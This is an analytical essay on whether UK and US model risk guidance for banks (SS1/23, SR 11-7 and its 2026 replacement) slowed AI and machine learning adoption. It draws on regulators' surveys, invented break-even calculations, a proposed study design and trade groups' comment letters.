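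The Bank of England and FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. By then generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions by staff. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments.

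*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that operations and IT had grown to about 31% of systems, and that no other area had more than 11%. Firms rated only about 7% of systems as high in materiality, but there were more such systems than in 2024, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. The number of responding firms rose by two-thirds, so the average firm may have had no more high-materiality systems than before.

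AI is common in office work and rare in important decisions, as one would expect if model risk rules were pushing it towards lightly reviewed uses. The ratings may exaggerate this pattern. The regulators' 2024 definition of materiality closely follows the PRA's wording for ranking models, and a high rank brings stricter validation, so a covered bank has a reason to rate a borderline system as medium. The PRA tries to limit this by having someone independent recheck the ranks.

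But generative AI is well suited to searching documents and writing code, so firms would probably have started with those uses even without a rule. A few firms also heavily influence these percentages. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total in 2026, so if several of them gave their staff dozens of minor tools, the high-materiality share would fall even if nothing changed at other firms.

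### Where model risk rules ranked among the obstacles

In 2019 firms said their main constraints were internal. The web summary, the Bank of England and FCA's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), says that firms did not see regulation as a barrier, but in the full report the Bank of England wrote that they did not regard it as an "unjustified barrier". The word "unjustified" matters because a validation requirement may slow a firm's adoption of machine learning even if the firm thinks the requirement is justified.

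In 2019, 57% of the firms using machine learning governed it through their existing model risk framework or enterprise risk function. That year's results therefore show model risk management mainly as something firms used, and it did not rank among the obstacles.

Three years later, 47% of firms said that PRA or FCA regulation constrained their use of machine learning. Most of them thought the constraint was small, and 5% of all firms called it large. About a quarter of firms attributed the constraint to a lack of clarity in existing regulation. The regulators asked about their rules as a whole, so the survey did not rank model risk rules separately.

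The 2022 survey also contains some evidence for the opposite effect, in which validation makes managers more willing to rely on machine learning. When the regulators asked what firms had learned from deploying the technology, the most common answer was the need for good governance frameworks, such as model risk management. But the firms were answering their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to praise governance.

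The 2024 survey ranks regulatory constraints in the most detail. Data protection and privacy came first, with 23% of firms calling it a large constraint, 29% a medium one and 10% a small one. Rules on resilience and cybersecurity came second, with 12% of firms calling them a large constraint. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, came third, with 5% calling it large. Model risk rules were not among the top three, even though SS1/23 had taken effect that May.

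Firms complained more widely about obstacles outside regulation. A quarter of firms called a shortage of skills a large constraint, and 81% called it a constraint of some size. The figures for explainability were 16% and 79%. Safety, security and robustness ranked first overall.

These answers probably understate the effect of model risk rules. Explainability may be an obstacle for a bank because its validators demand explanations, and a bank with a skills shortage may lack people to validate machine learning as well as people to build it. These banks could reasonably tick "explainability" or "skills" and leave regulation blank. The low rank of model risk rules in 2024 is fairly good evidence that firms did not see them as a leading obstacle, but weaker evidence that the rules had little effect.

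In 2026 model risk management ranked first in answers to a different question, about governance difficulties. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk principles to models supplied by vendors. Such difficulty does not necessarily stop a firm from buying a vendor's system. When the regulators asked what constrained the adoption of vendors' AI, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint, and 34% named limited transparency.

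### Why the rise does not measure the rule's effect

Before the rule, the share of surveyed firms using machine learning fell from two-thirds in 2019 to 58% in 2022. The 2022 report instead shows a rise, from 67% to 72%, because its 72% also includes firms that were still developing applications. The fall probably occurred because different firms answered, not because firms abandoned machine learning.

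The mix of respondents can noticeably change the overall figure. In 2024, insurers and international banks made up 37 of the 118 respondents, and about 95% of them used AI. Overall, 75% of respondents used AI, which implies that about 66% of the other 81 firms did. If another 37 insurers and international banks had replied and given similar answers, the overall figure would have been about 80% without any firm changing its behaviour. That five-point increase would be nearly half of the rise from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026.

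The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between the surveys. When the 2026 survey opened, Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that it was voluntary. Firms with something to report may be more likely to take part. In 2019, the Bank of England suspected that some firms had not replied because they had no machine learning.

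Generative AI makes the surveys even harder to compare. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the regulators published that year's results. A building society that bought its staff a writing assistant in 2025 could count as a user of AI in 2026, even if it still made every lending decision with a regression. The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence about the uses that model risk rules affect most. The share of lending or pricing decisions that firms make with machine learning would be a better measure, but the surveys do not report it.

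The rule also doesn't divide the surveys cleanly into before and after. The PRA consulted on the principles in 2022, published them in May 2023, and expected banks to assess themselves and plan improvements before the principles took effect in May 2024. The 2022 survey is therefore the last possible baseline, and the 2024 results appeared only six months after the principles took effect. The PRA also already had model risk principles for stress-testing models, and 67% of firms using machine learning in 2022 said they had model risk frameworks for it. For a bank that already validated its models properly, SS1/23 may have changed little except who was accountable.

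### Are insurers a fair comparison?

Insurers had access to the same improved software and generative AI as covered banks but were outside the principles, so comparing the two groups is one way to allow for changes in technology. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, compared with an average of 66% for the group that included UK banks. This might suggest that SS1/23 held banks back.

But insurers were ahead of banks before the PRA proposed the principles. In 2019 the median insurer had 7.5 live machine learning applications and the median bank had 5.5. Insurers use detailed customer data to price millions of policies, so machine learning suits their main business.

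The 50 UK banks that replied in 2024 include building societies and other deposit-takers, and the regulators did not report separate results for those with permission to use their own capital models. The rule may cover international banks that operate through a UK subsidiary with that permission, but not those that operate through a branch. Because 94% of the international banks used AI, counting them as covered or not covered could change the comparison considerably.

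The largest banks are the most likely to be covered by the principles, and they reported far more uses of AI than other firms. The median was 39 uses at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks, against nine for all respondents. Size alone could explain the difference, as it could among US banks, so these figures don't prove that the principles encourage AI. The insurers' lead doesn't prove that the principles discourage it either.

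Even with separate figures for covered banks, the share of firms using AI would be a poor measure because nearly all insurers already use it. Suppose the share rose from 70% to 85% at covered banks and from 95% to 100% at insurers. Subtracting the insurers' increase from the banks' would suggest that the principles raised the share by 10 percentage points, even though the insurers' share could not have risen any further. The number of high-materiality systems per firm would avoid this problem because it has no upper limit.

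Insurers also face model rules, since those that calculate capital with their own models need the PRA's approval under a separate regime. Comparing banks with other banks would be more useful. The PRA knows which banks have permission to use their own capital models, and it left the others out of the new rule for administrative reasons. The regulators could publish survey results for medium-sized banks with and without that permission. These banks would still differ in size and skill, but much less than a bank differs from an insurer.

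### Vendors' systems and checks after launch

The 2026 findings are more useful for showing how firms govern AI. Outside suppliers provided 39% of reported systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. They provided 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024. These figures imply that firms rated nearly 10% of suppliers' systems as high-materiality, compared with about 5% of those they built themselves.

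Firms also understood vendors' systems much less well than those they developed themselves. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of vendors' systems, compared with 77% for internal ones, and that 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor.

Under SS1/23, a covered bank must satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as its own models. It must also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model using its own results. When banks pointed out that they could not always reproduce a vendor's documentation, the PRA accepted that vendors need not disclose proprietary information. The PRA asks for enough detail to validate the bank's use of the model, which may be much less than a validator would need to assess the model itself.

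A bank can still learn a good deal from its own results. Suppose it buys a language model to pick out serious complaints from customers' emails. It cannot inspect the training data, but staff can read 400 emails and compare their judgement with the model's, without knowing how the model works. If the model gets 20 wrong, the error rate is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. The bank has to repeat the test to detect later changes. If the vendor updates the model and a new sample of 400 contains 36 errors, the rate has risen to 9%, and the bank has good reason to investigate.

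Many firms may not be doing so. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the 2026 survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. SS1/23 includes both monitoring and periodic revalidation for the banks it covers. The 105 firms include many that the principles do not cover, and low-stakes tools may need little attention, so these figures do not show how many banks fall short. They do suggest that having an AI policy is weak evidence that a firm would notice a system getting worse.

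The Treasury has dealt with part of the vendor problem by designating four cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, as critical third parties. Financial regulators were due to start overseeing them directly in July 2026. That oversight concerns resilience, such as whether a provider's failure could disrupt many firms at once. Banks are still responsible for checking whether a model gives good answers.

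UK regulators have so far kept the principles and added advice. On 1 April, Breeden and Woods replied to ministers who had written to them about AI-driven innovation (*The Bank Of England And The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's Response*, 2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) summarises the regulators' position that month. Industry had told the regulators that existing frameworks did not block safe adoption, but wanted practical guidance and closer scrutiny of vendors' models and data. That feedback came from a consultation that began in 2022, so it mostly reflects what firms expected of the principles before they had used them.

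In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing programmes for firms. Officials have also questioned one of the most popular safeguards, having a person approve what an AI system does. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, put more weight on keeping overall accountability. SS1/23 already assigns that accountability to a named senior manager. That manager depends heavily on the monitoring that only about half of firms reported when the bank cannot inspect a vendor's system.

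## Large banks, small banks and fintech firms compared

The largest UK banks reported several times as many uses of AI as the typical firm, even though supervisors watch them most closely. Large American banks are also ahead of small ones in adopting AI. Model risk rules could still slow adoption at every bank, with the largest staying ahead because they spread the cost of compliance over more loans. In that case, the guidance would have deterred mainly banks too small to spread the cost this way.

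### The smallest bank that breaks even

Consider an invented bank that is deciding whether to replace its regression with a boosted-tree model. The new model would add 0.1% of the loan book to profit each year for three years, after which the bank would have to rebuild it. Validation and upkeep cost $700,000 in all, whatever the bank's size. If $C$ is the cost, $g$ the yearly gain as a share of the book and $T$ the years of benefit, the smallest loan book that covers the cost is

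$$B=\frac{C}{gT}=\frac{700{,}000}{0.001\times 3}\approx 233\text{ million dollars}$$

A bank with $1 billion of loans would gain $3 million, or $2.3 million net, while a bank with $100 million of loans would gain $300,000 but make a net loss of $400,000.

If validation takes a year and the model still goes out of date on the original schedule, the bank gets only two years of benefit, and the loan book needed to break even rises to $350 million. A bank with $300 million of loans would then reject a model it would have adopted without the delay. A bank with $10 billion of loans would lose far more money from the delay, $10 million, but would still adopt the model.

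A sensible bank would test a new lending model without any prompting, so the guidance accounts for only part of the $700,000. If the bank would have spent $200,000 anyway, its break-even loan book without the guidance is $67 million, and the guidance changes the decision only for banks with between $67 million and $233 million of loans. But a model seldom covers a bank's whole loan book. If this one covers only car loans, which make up a fifth of the bank's lending, the bank needs about $1.17 billion of loans in total to break even under the guidance.

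Buying a model spreads the development cost over many banks, but each bank still has to do some checking. Under the FDIC's version of the Federal Reserve and OCC text, less complex banks that rely on vendors may not need their own model developers, but they should still choose models and variables that suit their size and business.

### Which small banks the guidance reached

The Federal Reserve and the OCC began applying the guidance in 2011 to banks of all sizes, though they expected less of banks with few and simple models. The FDIC did not adopt it until 7 June 2017. Its *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) generally applied the guidance to banks that had reported at least $1 billion of total assets in each of their last four quarterly reports. Smaller banks were covered only if their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The FDIC reasoned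 that small banks' models were typically simple and that older guidance already dealt with many of them, such as those for interest-rate risk.

For most of the period, a national bank with $500 million of assets had to take the guidance into account, while a similar state bank supervised by the FDIC mostly did not. The exemption was less dependable for a bank that wanted to use machine learning, because an examiner could reasonably have called a boosted-tree model "complex" if it was used to decide most of the bank's loan applications.

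*Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) lists what a bank newly subject to the guidance had to set up before validating any models: a named person in charge, an inventory, a written policy with procedures, a tool for tiering models, document templates, and a plan to bring existing models up to standard. Most of these costs barely depend on how many loans the bank makes. Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz worked for Promontory, a consulting firm with an interest in selling such work, but their list follows the guidance closely.

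The FDIC had reportedly been applying the guidance to its larger and more complex banks for some time, so the 2017 change mainly affected banks not far above $1 billion in assets.

### How a study could use the date and the size line

That group is still enough for a study, at least on paper. Researchers would take banks with assets a little above and a little below $1 billion, and record which of them used machine learning before and after June 2017. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in the share using it, with $F$ for banks under the FDIC and $N$ for banks under the other two agencies:

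$$\text{effect}\approx(\Delta_{F,\text{above}}-\Delta_{F,\text{below}})-(\Delta_{N,\text{above}}-\Delta_{N,\text{below}})$$

Suppose use rises by 20 percentage points at FDIC banks above the line and by 25 points at those below it. At the other agencies' banks, it rises by 28 points above the line and 25 below. The rise above the line minus the rise below it is −5 points for FDIC banks and +3 for the others, so the estimate is that the FDIC's adoption of the guidance lowered use by 8 points.

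The second bracket removes the effects of anything else that changes for banks when they reach $1 billion. At the time, for instance, banks that reached that size also had to get an outside audit of their internal controls. Simply comparing FDIC banks above and below $1 billion would have mixed the effects of the two rules.

Sample size is the larger problem. If each of the four groups had 100 banks, about 30% of them used machine learning, and different banks answered each time, the margin of error would be around 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 8 points would take about 1,000 banks per group, more than there are near the threshold. Following the same banks over time would help, but perhaps not enough to detect a small effect.

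No published study appears to have used the 2017 date or the $1 billion threshold to measure adoption of machine learning, though the method is well established. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, used a Dodd-Frank Act rule that required banks above a certain size to appoint a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. It found no causal effect on bank risk, but it did not measure technology adoption.

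*U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025) draws on confidential responses to a Census Bureau survey and finds that the share of US banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019, around the time the FDIC adopted the guidance. AI use therefore did not come to a general halt, but the figures combine banks under all three agencies, so growth could still have been slower at the banks the guidance newly covered.

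The paper studies how AI affected lending. Banks that used it more made more loans to distant small businesses, with fewer defaults and lower interest rates. To test whether AI caused these differences, the paper uses each bank's distance from AI vendors, which works only if banks closer to vendors adopt more AI. Access to vendors was therefore one influence on adoption unrelated to supervision. Anyone with permission to use the survey responses could match them to each bank's size and supervisor, which are public, and try the comparison above.

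Company filings are another possible source of data on adoption. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) identifies banks that have adopted generative AI by searching their quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission for terms such as "large language model". This gives a dated record for each bank, but the record depends on what banks choose to write about AI as much as on their use of it. Many small banks are privately held and file no such reports.

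### What the OCC corrected in 2025

The best evidence that small banks did too much validation comes from the OCC, one of the agencies behind the 2011 guidance. The guidance calls for a yearly review of each model, which may be fairly brief, and describes repeating the full validation "at some fixed interval" as good practice. In Bulletin 2025-26, published on 6 October 2025, the OCC wrote that this interval had sometimes been taken to mean a year. It said that even small, less complex banks had run full validations annually, or had set up in-house modelling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

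The OCC told community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion of assets, that the guidance did not require annual validation. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, as long as its approach was reasonable for its risks. The OCC said it would tell its examiners the same, which suggests that some of them had also thought annual validation was required.

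In the invented example, suppose that $450,000 of the $700,000 pays for three annual validations. A bank that validates only once spends $400,000, and its break-even book falls from $233 million to $133 million. Reading the rules as requiring annual validation would have deterred every bank with a book between those two sizes, although the OCC says it never required this.

The bulletin doesn't say how many banks did more than necessary, what they spent, or whether any gave up a machine learning model because of it. The OCC was also trying to reduce regulatory burden at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but it had little to gain from inventing a misunderstanding of its own text.

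The date is not much use for measuring an effect on adoption because the agencies replaced the guidance only six months later. The new text generally does not apply to banks with $30 billion or less, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Small banks may still face new questions from state examiners. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

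### What small banks say holds them back

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state banking agencies, surveys community banks every year. The 268 banks that replied to the survey in CSBS (2025) each had less than $10 billion in assets, and about 69% of them had between $100 million and $1 billion. When asked to choose the biggest obstacle to new technology, 41% chose the cost of implementing it or their ability to implement it. About 16% chose cybersecurity, and another 16% chose the limitations of their core provider, the company that runs a bank's main account-keeping software.

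Regulation was not one of the listed answers, so a banker who worried about validation may have ticked "cost". In a separate question about challenges to adopting technology over the next five years, 41% named regulatory changes, fewer than named cybersecurity (66%), slow core providers (62%) or the rate of spending (59%). The banks also attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs, and over a quarter of their consulting costs, to regulatory compliance. An outside validator's fee would probably fall under one of those headings, but so would much work unrelated to models.

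The banks chose whether to reply, and CSBS did not test whether those that did were typical. Even so, the answers suggest that many small banks had little scope to use machine learning in lending. Only about 13% offered automated loan underwriting, and more than 70% had no plans to start. Over two-thirds relied on their core provider for digital banking and were not looking for another partner. Such a bank gets machine learning when its provider sells it, however quickly the bank can validate a model. The executives Ni (2026) interviewed for *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* therefore wanted regulators to set standards for vendors.

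Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* (2026), a consulting firm's survey of community banks early this year, ranks obstacles to AI more directly. Half of the banks named limited in-house expertise, and a quarter named regulatory uncertainty. Consultants sell expertise, so the first figure may be biased in their favor, but it agrees with what larger firms told UK regulators about skills. Regulatory uncertainty seems to have been a real obstacle for a minority of small banks, though it may not have been about model risk.

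### Adoption by size in the United States

In the early figures, large banks were much more likely to use AI. PYMNTS's *Use Of AI To Lower Risk Has Nearly Tripled Among Financial Institutions* reported that 5.5% of US institutions used AI in 2018 and 16% in 2021. Among banks with more than $100 billion in assets, the share was 79%. The study was part of a vendor-linked series on credit risk, and its averages are hard to reconcile with the Census figure of 43% of banks in 2019. The two surveys evidently defined AI differently or sampled very different institutions.

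By 2026 small banks had also begun to use AI, though cautiously. In the CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53% said they were piloting AI or using it in a limited way for specific functions. SAS, which sells AI software to banks, reports in its *SMB study* (2026) that small banks, credit unions and lenders are among the leaders in AI use for businesses of their size but lag in using it at scale. If its ranking is right, supervision has not left small banks behind small firms in other industries, at least in their use of AI in general.

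The differences in AI skill between large and small institutions appear modest. The trade newspaper American Banker surveyed 206 banking professionals in March for *Banks and credit unions say they're growing more fluent in AI* (2026). According to EMARKETER's *Small and midsize financial institutions risk falling further behind in AI literacy*, 73% of national banks rated their staff as at least moderately fluent in AI, against 61% of community banks and 57% of both midsize banks and credit unions. With so few respondents in each group, the difference between community and midsize banks could easily be due to chance. The institutions also rated themselves, and 27% had no measure of AI literacy to base a rating on.

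Finance as a whole uses AI more than most industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the shares of businesses that had used AI in the two weeks before they answered, in the survey round that ended on 3 May:

| Industry | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| All industries | 19.8% |
| Retail trade | about 14% |

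The national rate of AI use had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The finance figure covers insurance agencies and investment advisers as well as banks, and a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI to approve mortgages or to draft emails.

The wording of the survey question has a large effect on reported AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts use under the old question at no more than about 13% in September 2025, even among the largest firms. Under the new question, use had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among firms with 20 to 49 employees by October 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues,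 2026) surveyed executives and found that 69% of firms used AI. A difference between two surveys that asked different questions is therefore not evidence of a trend or an effect of supervision.

### Fintech firms lead worldwide

Fintech firms report more advanced AI adoption than traditional financial institutions, even though they tend to be much smaller than the banks they compete with. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintech firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Of the fintech firms, 47% described their adoption as advanced, meaning that they were scaling AI up or transforming the business with it, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. Transforming the business was the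 higher of these two stages, reported by 19% of fintech firms and 6% of traditional institutions.

The two groups were not random samples, and firms rated their own progress. In random samples of the same size, the 17-point gap would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it would probably not be due to chance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had also studied AI adoption in both groups for a 2020 report with the World Economic Forum. The Institute of International Finance's 2018 survey on money laundering covered only banks and insurers, so it does not help with this comparison.

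In the Cambridge survey, fintech firms differed most clearly from traditional institutions in their investment in AI and the preparedness of their staff. Traditional institutions also complained more about the availability and quality of their data (49% against 34%) and kept more of their computing on their own premises or in local clouds (39% against 23%). The same differences in systems and data complicated the comparison of American banks with online lenders, but here they appear in a worldwide sample of firms, most of which never came under the US guidance. Other countries have their own rules for banks, though, so the survey cannot show how large the gap would be without any supervision.

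Traditional institutions may also have had less to gain from AI. Some 56% of fintech firms said AI had raised their profitability, compared with 34% of traditional institutions. A bank that expected little extra profit would have adopted AI slowly whatever the rules were. Causation could also run the other way, if banks earned less from AI because they had confined it to minor tasks.

The survey's spending figures suggest that a fixed validation cost might matter a lot. Of the financial firms surveyed, 53% spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, while the invented bank's $700,000 over three years comes to about $233,000 a year. Many of the low spenders use generative AI bought from outside, which needs no costly development, and a full validation like the one in the example would have cost them more than the technology itself.

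### Do large banks use more AI because of supervision?

A defender of the guidance can point out that the banks under the strictest supervision became some of the heaviest users of machine learning, as one would expect if validation made managers more willing to trust it. If 79% of banks above $100 billion used AI in 2021, the guidance could have kept at most 21% of them from using it at all, though it could still have kept the rest from using it widely or in lending.

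But large banks also have more data, specialists and money. American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026) describes large national banks as the biggest spenders on AI. Suppose that these advantages alone would put machine learning use at large banks 40 percentage points above use at small ones, and that the guidance lowers use by 15 points at large banks and 5 points at small ones. Large banks would still lead by 30 points, and an observer who saw only that lead might think supervision had caused it.

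Large firms lead in AI use even in industries without bank supervisors. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census working paper, reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the winter of 2025–26, compared with 18% of all firms. Model risk guidance does not apply to software companies or consultancies, yet their largest firms use AI about as much as the largest firms in finance. Supervision therefore probably explains little of the large banks' lead.

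The similar share of AI users in the two industries is weaker evidence that supervision did no harm. Firms in the survey used AI most often for sales and marketing, strategy and IT, where a bank would seldom need a full validation. The shares could easily be similar even if banks held back from using machine learning to decide on loans.

Compliance probably weighed most heavily on smaller banks relative to their size, since its costs are largely fixed and the OCC has acknowledged that some banks did more than they needed to. It is less likely to be the main reason the smallest banks adopted little machine learning, because the FDIC did not apply the guidance to many of them and most depended on vendors. Banks with $1 billion to $30 billion of assets deserve closer study. They came under the guidance whichever agency supervised them, and many could afford to build or buy a lending model but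 not a large team to validate it. The surveys of community banks cover only those with up to $10 billion of assets, and none of the published figures separate a bank's lending models from its office software.

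## The 2026 rewrite and the exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, less demanding version. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, code or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Banks' trade groups had spent the previous year telling the federal government that the old guidance slowed banks' use of AI. But the largest banks' trade group had defended that guidance in 2021, so the complaints need scrutiny before anyone treats the rewrite as proof that they were right.

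### The case that the guidance slowed adoption

In March 2021 the FDIC and four other agencies asked for comments on how financial firms used AI, how they controlled it, and what made it hard to adopt. Some banks suspected that new rules would follow. According to Risk.net's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, they worried that the agencies would stifle promising methods for everything from credit decisions to stress tests.

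The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, replied that new rules were unnecessary. It called the 2011 guidance "generally principles-based and flexible enough to cover risks related to AI", and said its members knew of no AI risk that existing frameworks could not control. It did complain that AI models often had to meet a higher standard of explainability than traditional ones, and said a general requirement to explain every AI model would "significantly stifle innovation".

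The letter also says that a bank may decide against a model that affects customers if it is too complex for consumers or regulators to understand easily, even when the bank can identify the main factors behind the results. The institute called this aversion appropriate but asked the agencies to help banks overcome it. This is some evidence that opacity kept machine learning out of consumer decisions, but the legal duty to give declined applicants reasons could have had the same effect.

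By April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute (BPI) wanted the agencies to repeal SR 11-7, but many of the people who ran model risk at its member banks did not. Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reported that senior model risk executives wanted consistent supervision and audit instead. These executives had an interest in keeping guidance that gave them authority inside their banks, but they also knew well what it required.

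In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules hindered AI. The institute replied that supervision "often discourages, rather than incentivizes, responsible AI innovation", according to PYMNTS. In the same letter, which also reported the delays of up to nine months, the institute argued that the guidance was designed for deterministic models used in capital and liquidity calculations. It asked the agencies to exempt some uses, such as writing assistants, natural-language search and cybersecurity monitoring, and to spare lower-risk models the most burdensome independent validation.

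The history in that argument is too narrow, because the OCC listed credit scoring among the routine uses of models as early as 2000. The nine-month figure is also a maximum. If 19 tools took one month each and a twentieth took nine, "up to nine months" would be true, but the average would be 1.4 months.

Still, the institute had a good reason to change its mind between 2021 and 2025. ChatGPT was released in that period, and validators cannot easily back-test a system that may answer the same question differently each time. The politics had also changed. In 2021, praising the existing guidance was a sensible way to discourage new rules, but by 2025 the administration was looking for rules to remove.

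The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), whose members are retail banks, mostly with more than $10 billion in assets, asked for clarification of the guidance but opposed a comprehensive overhaul. It wrote that the guidance had "the right foundational building blocks" but that the documentation, testing and validation it called for could slow the adoption of AI, particularly for low-risk uses.

The association's letter was more specific than most about the problems. The 2011 definition covered methods that produce "quantitative estimates", and the association pointed out that it was unclear whether a paragraph written by a language model counted as one. Smaller banks lacked the bargaining power to get test results from large AI vendors. Examiners could also criticise a bank's paperwork when no model had done any harm, whereas a non-bank would usually face scrutiny only for breaking a law.

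The American Bankers Association wanted the agencies to revise the guidance after public comment, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), though it also cited the guidance as evidence that banks' AI was already well supervised. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA, 2025) asked for an update with standards better suited to small banks.

The Bank Policy Institute in 2021 and the Consumer Bankers Association in 2025 both wanted model risk standards to apply to non-banks as well. This suggests that they considered the guidance workable but burdensome for their members, and wanted competitors to share the burden. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers continued the argument after the 2026 rewrite. Commenting on a June 2026 report by the Financial Stability Board, they wrote that strict expectations for banks alone could discourage banks from adopting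 AI and move activity to less regulated firms.

The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud argued for continuing to rely on existing model risk frameworks for generative AI. Google sells AI to banks, so it benefits if banks believe they can validate these systems with methods they already have.

The replies support the fairly modest claim that the guidance made banks spend time on tools that could do little damage and on vendors' systems they could not inspect. They are weaker evidence about machine learning in lending, where the trade groups had fewer specific complaints and consumer law also applied.

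### What the agencies changed

Supervisors had become more sympathetic to banks' adoption of new technology by the end of 2025. In December the OCC warned that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The OCC still treated badly controlled technology as a risk.

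The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The main differences are these:

| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rules without underlying theory do not count |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss | Adverse financial consequences |
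| How strict the checks are | Depends on risk, but the bank reviews every model at least once a year | Depends on materiality, with no fixed interval |
| Use before validation is complete | Possible with extra controls, for example when data are scarce | Also possible for an urgent business need |
| Who validates | People independent of development and use | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
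| Evidence that the design is sound | Theory, published research and testing | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than theory |
| Banks covered | All sizes at the Federal Reserve and OCC; generally $1 billion and above at the FDIC | Mainly banks above $30 billion |
| Departing from the text | No explicit disclaimer | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

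The new definition requires complexity but includes no test for it. A boosted-tree lending model clearly qualifies, and the agencies say that their principles cover AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It is unclear whether a short regression is complex enough. If it falls outside the definition, a bank has a new reason to keep it, as it does with fixed alert rules.

The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Banks now have less official text to comply with, but also less guidance on what examiners will ask.

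Materiality combines a model's exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, with its purpose. The agencies treat materiality separately from inherent risk, which comes from complexity, assumptions and poor data. A neural network that forecasts how much cash a bank's ATMs will need has fairly high inherent risk but little materiality. If the bank deems the model immaterial, it may only have to list the model, monitor it, and watch for changes that would increase its materiality.

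The consulting firm Charles River Associates (2026) reports that many practitioners welcome the chance to concentrate on models that support material decisions. The effect on staffing could be large. A hypothetical bank with 600 models, each needing two weeks of a validator's time a year, has 1,200 weeks of work, enough for 25 people working 48 weeks each. If the bank deems 400 of the models immaterial and spends one day a year on each, it needs 10 validators.

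The bank could then assign the other 15 to machine learning models, which would shorten the queue for validation. If it cut their jobs instead, a new lending model would wait about as long as before. No published figures yet show which option banks have chosen. Either way, the guidance makes low-stakes machine learning cheaper, so it may reinforce banks' tendency to use the technology where little depends on it.

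Letting banks use a model before its validation is complete addresses delay more directly. A bank facing a new kind of card fraud could deploy an updated model immediately, restrict it to certain payments, and finish the validation later. The bank still has to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and decide what controls it needs. But the agencies do not define "urgent business need", and a manager who fears losing customers to a competitor could easily claim one.

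The new language on organisational structure should help banks with few specialists. A machine learning expert from another development team might now review a model, whereas under the 2011 guidance the review would more likely have gone to a separate validation group. The agencies still expect "effective challenge" from reviewers independent enough to stay objective. Objectivity could be hard to maintain if two teams review each other's models and each wants a quick approval.

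The change most helpful to machine learning is probably the one on conceptual soundness. Economic theory explains why missed payments predict default, but not why a model should have 1,414 trees. Under the new text, validators can rely on interpretability measures, such as Shapley values, or on a comparison with another model. Many banks already did this, so the main benefit is greater confidence that examiners will accept it. Neither method proves that a model is right, because Shapley values show which variables drive its predictions whether or not those predictions are correct, and the comparison model may share its errors.

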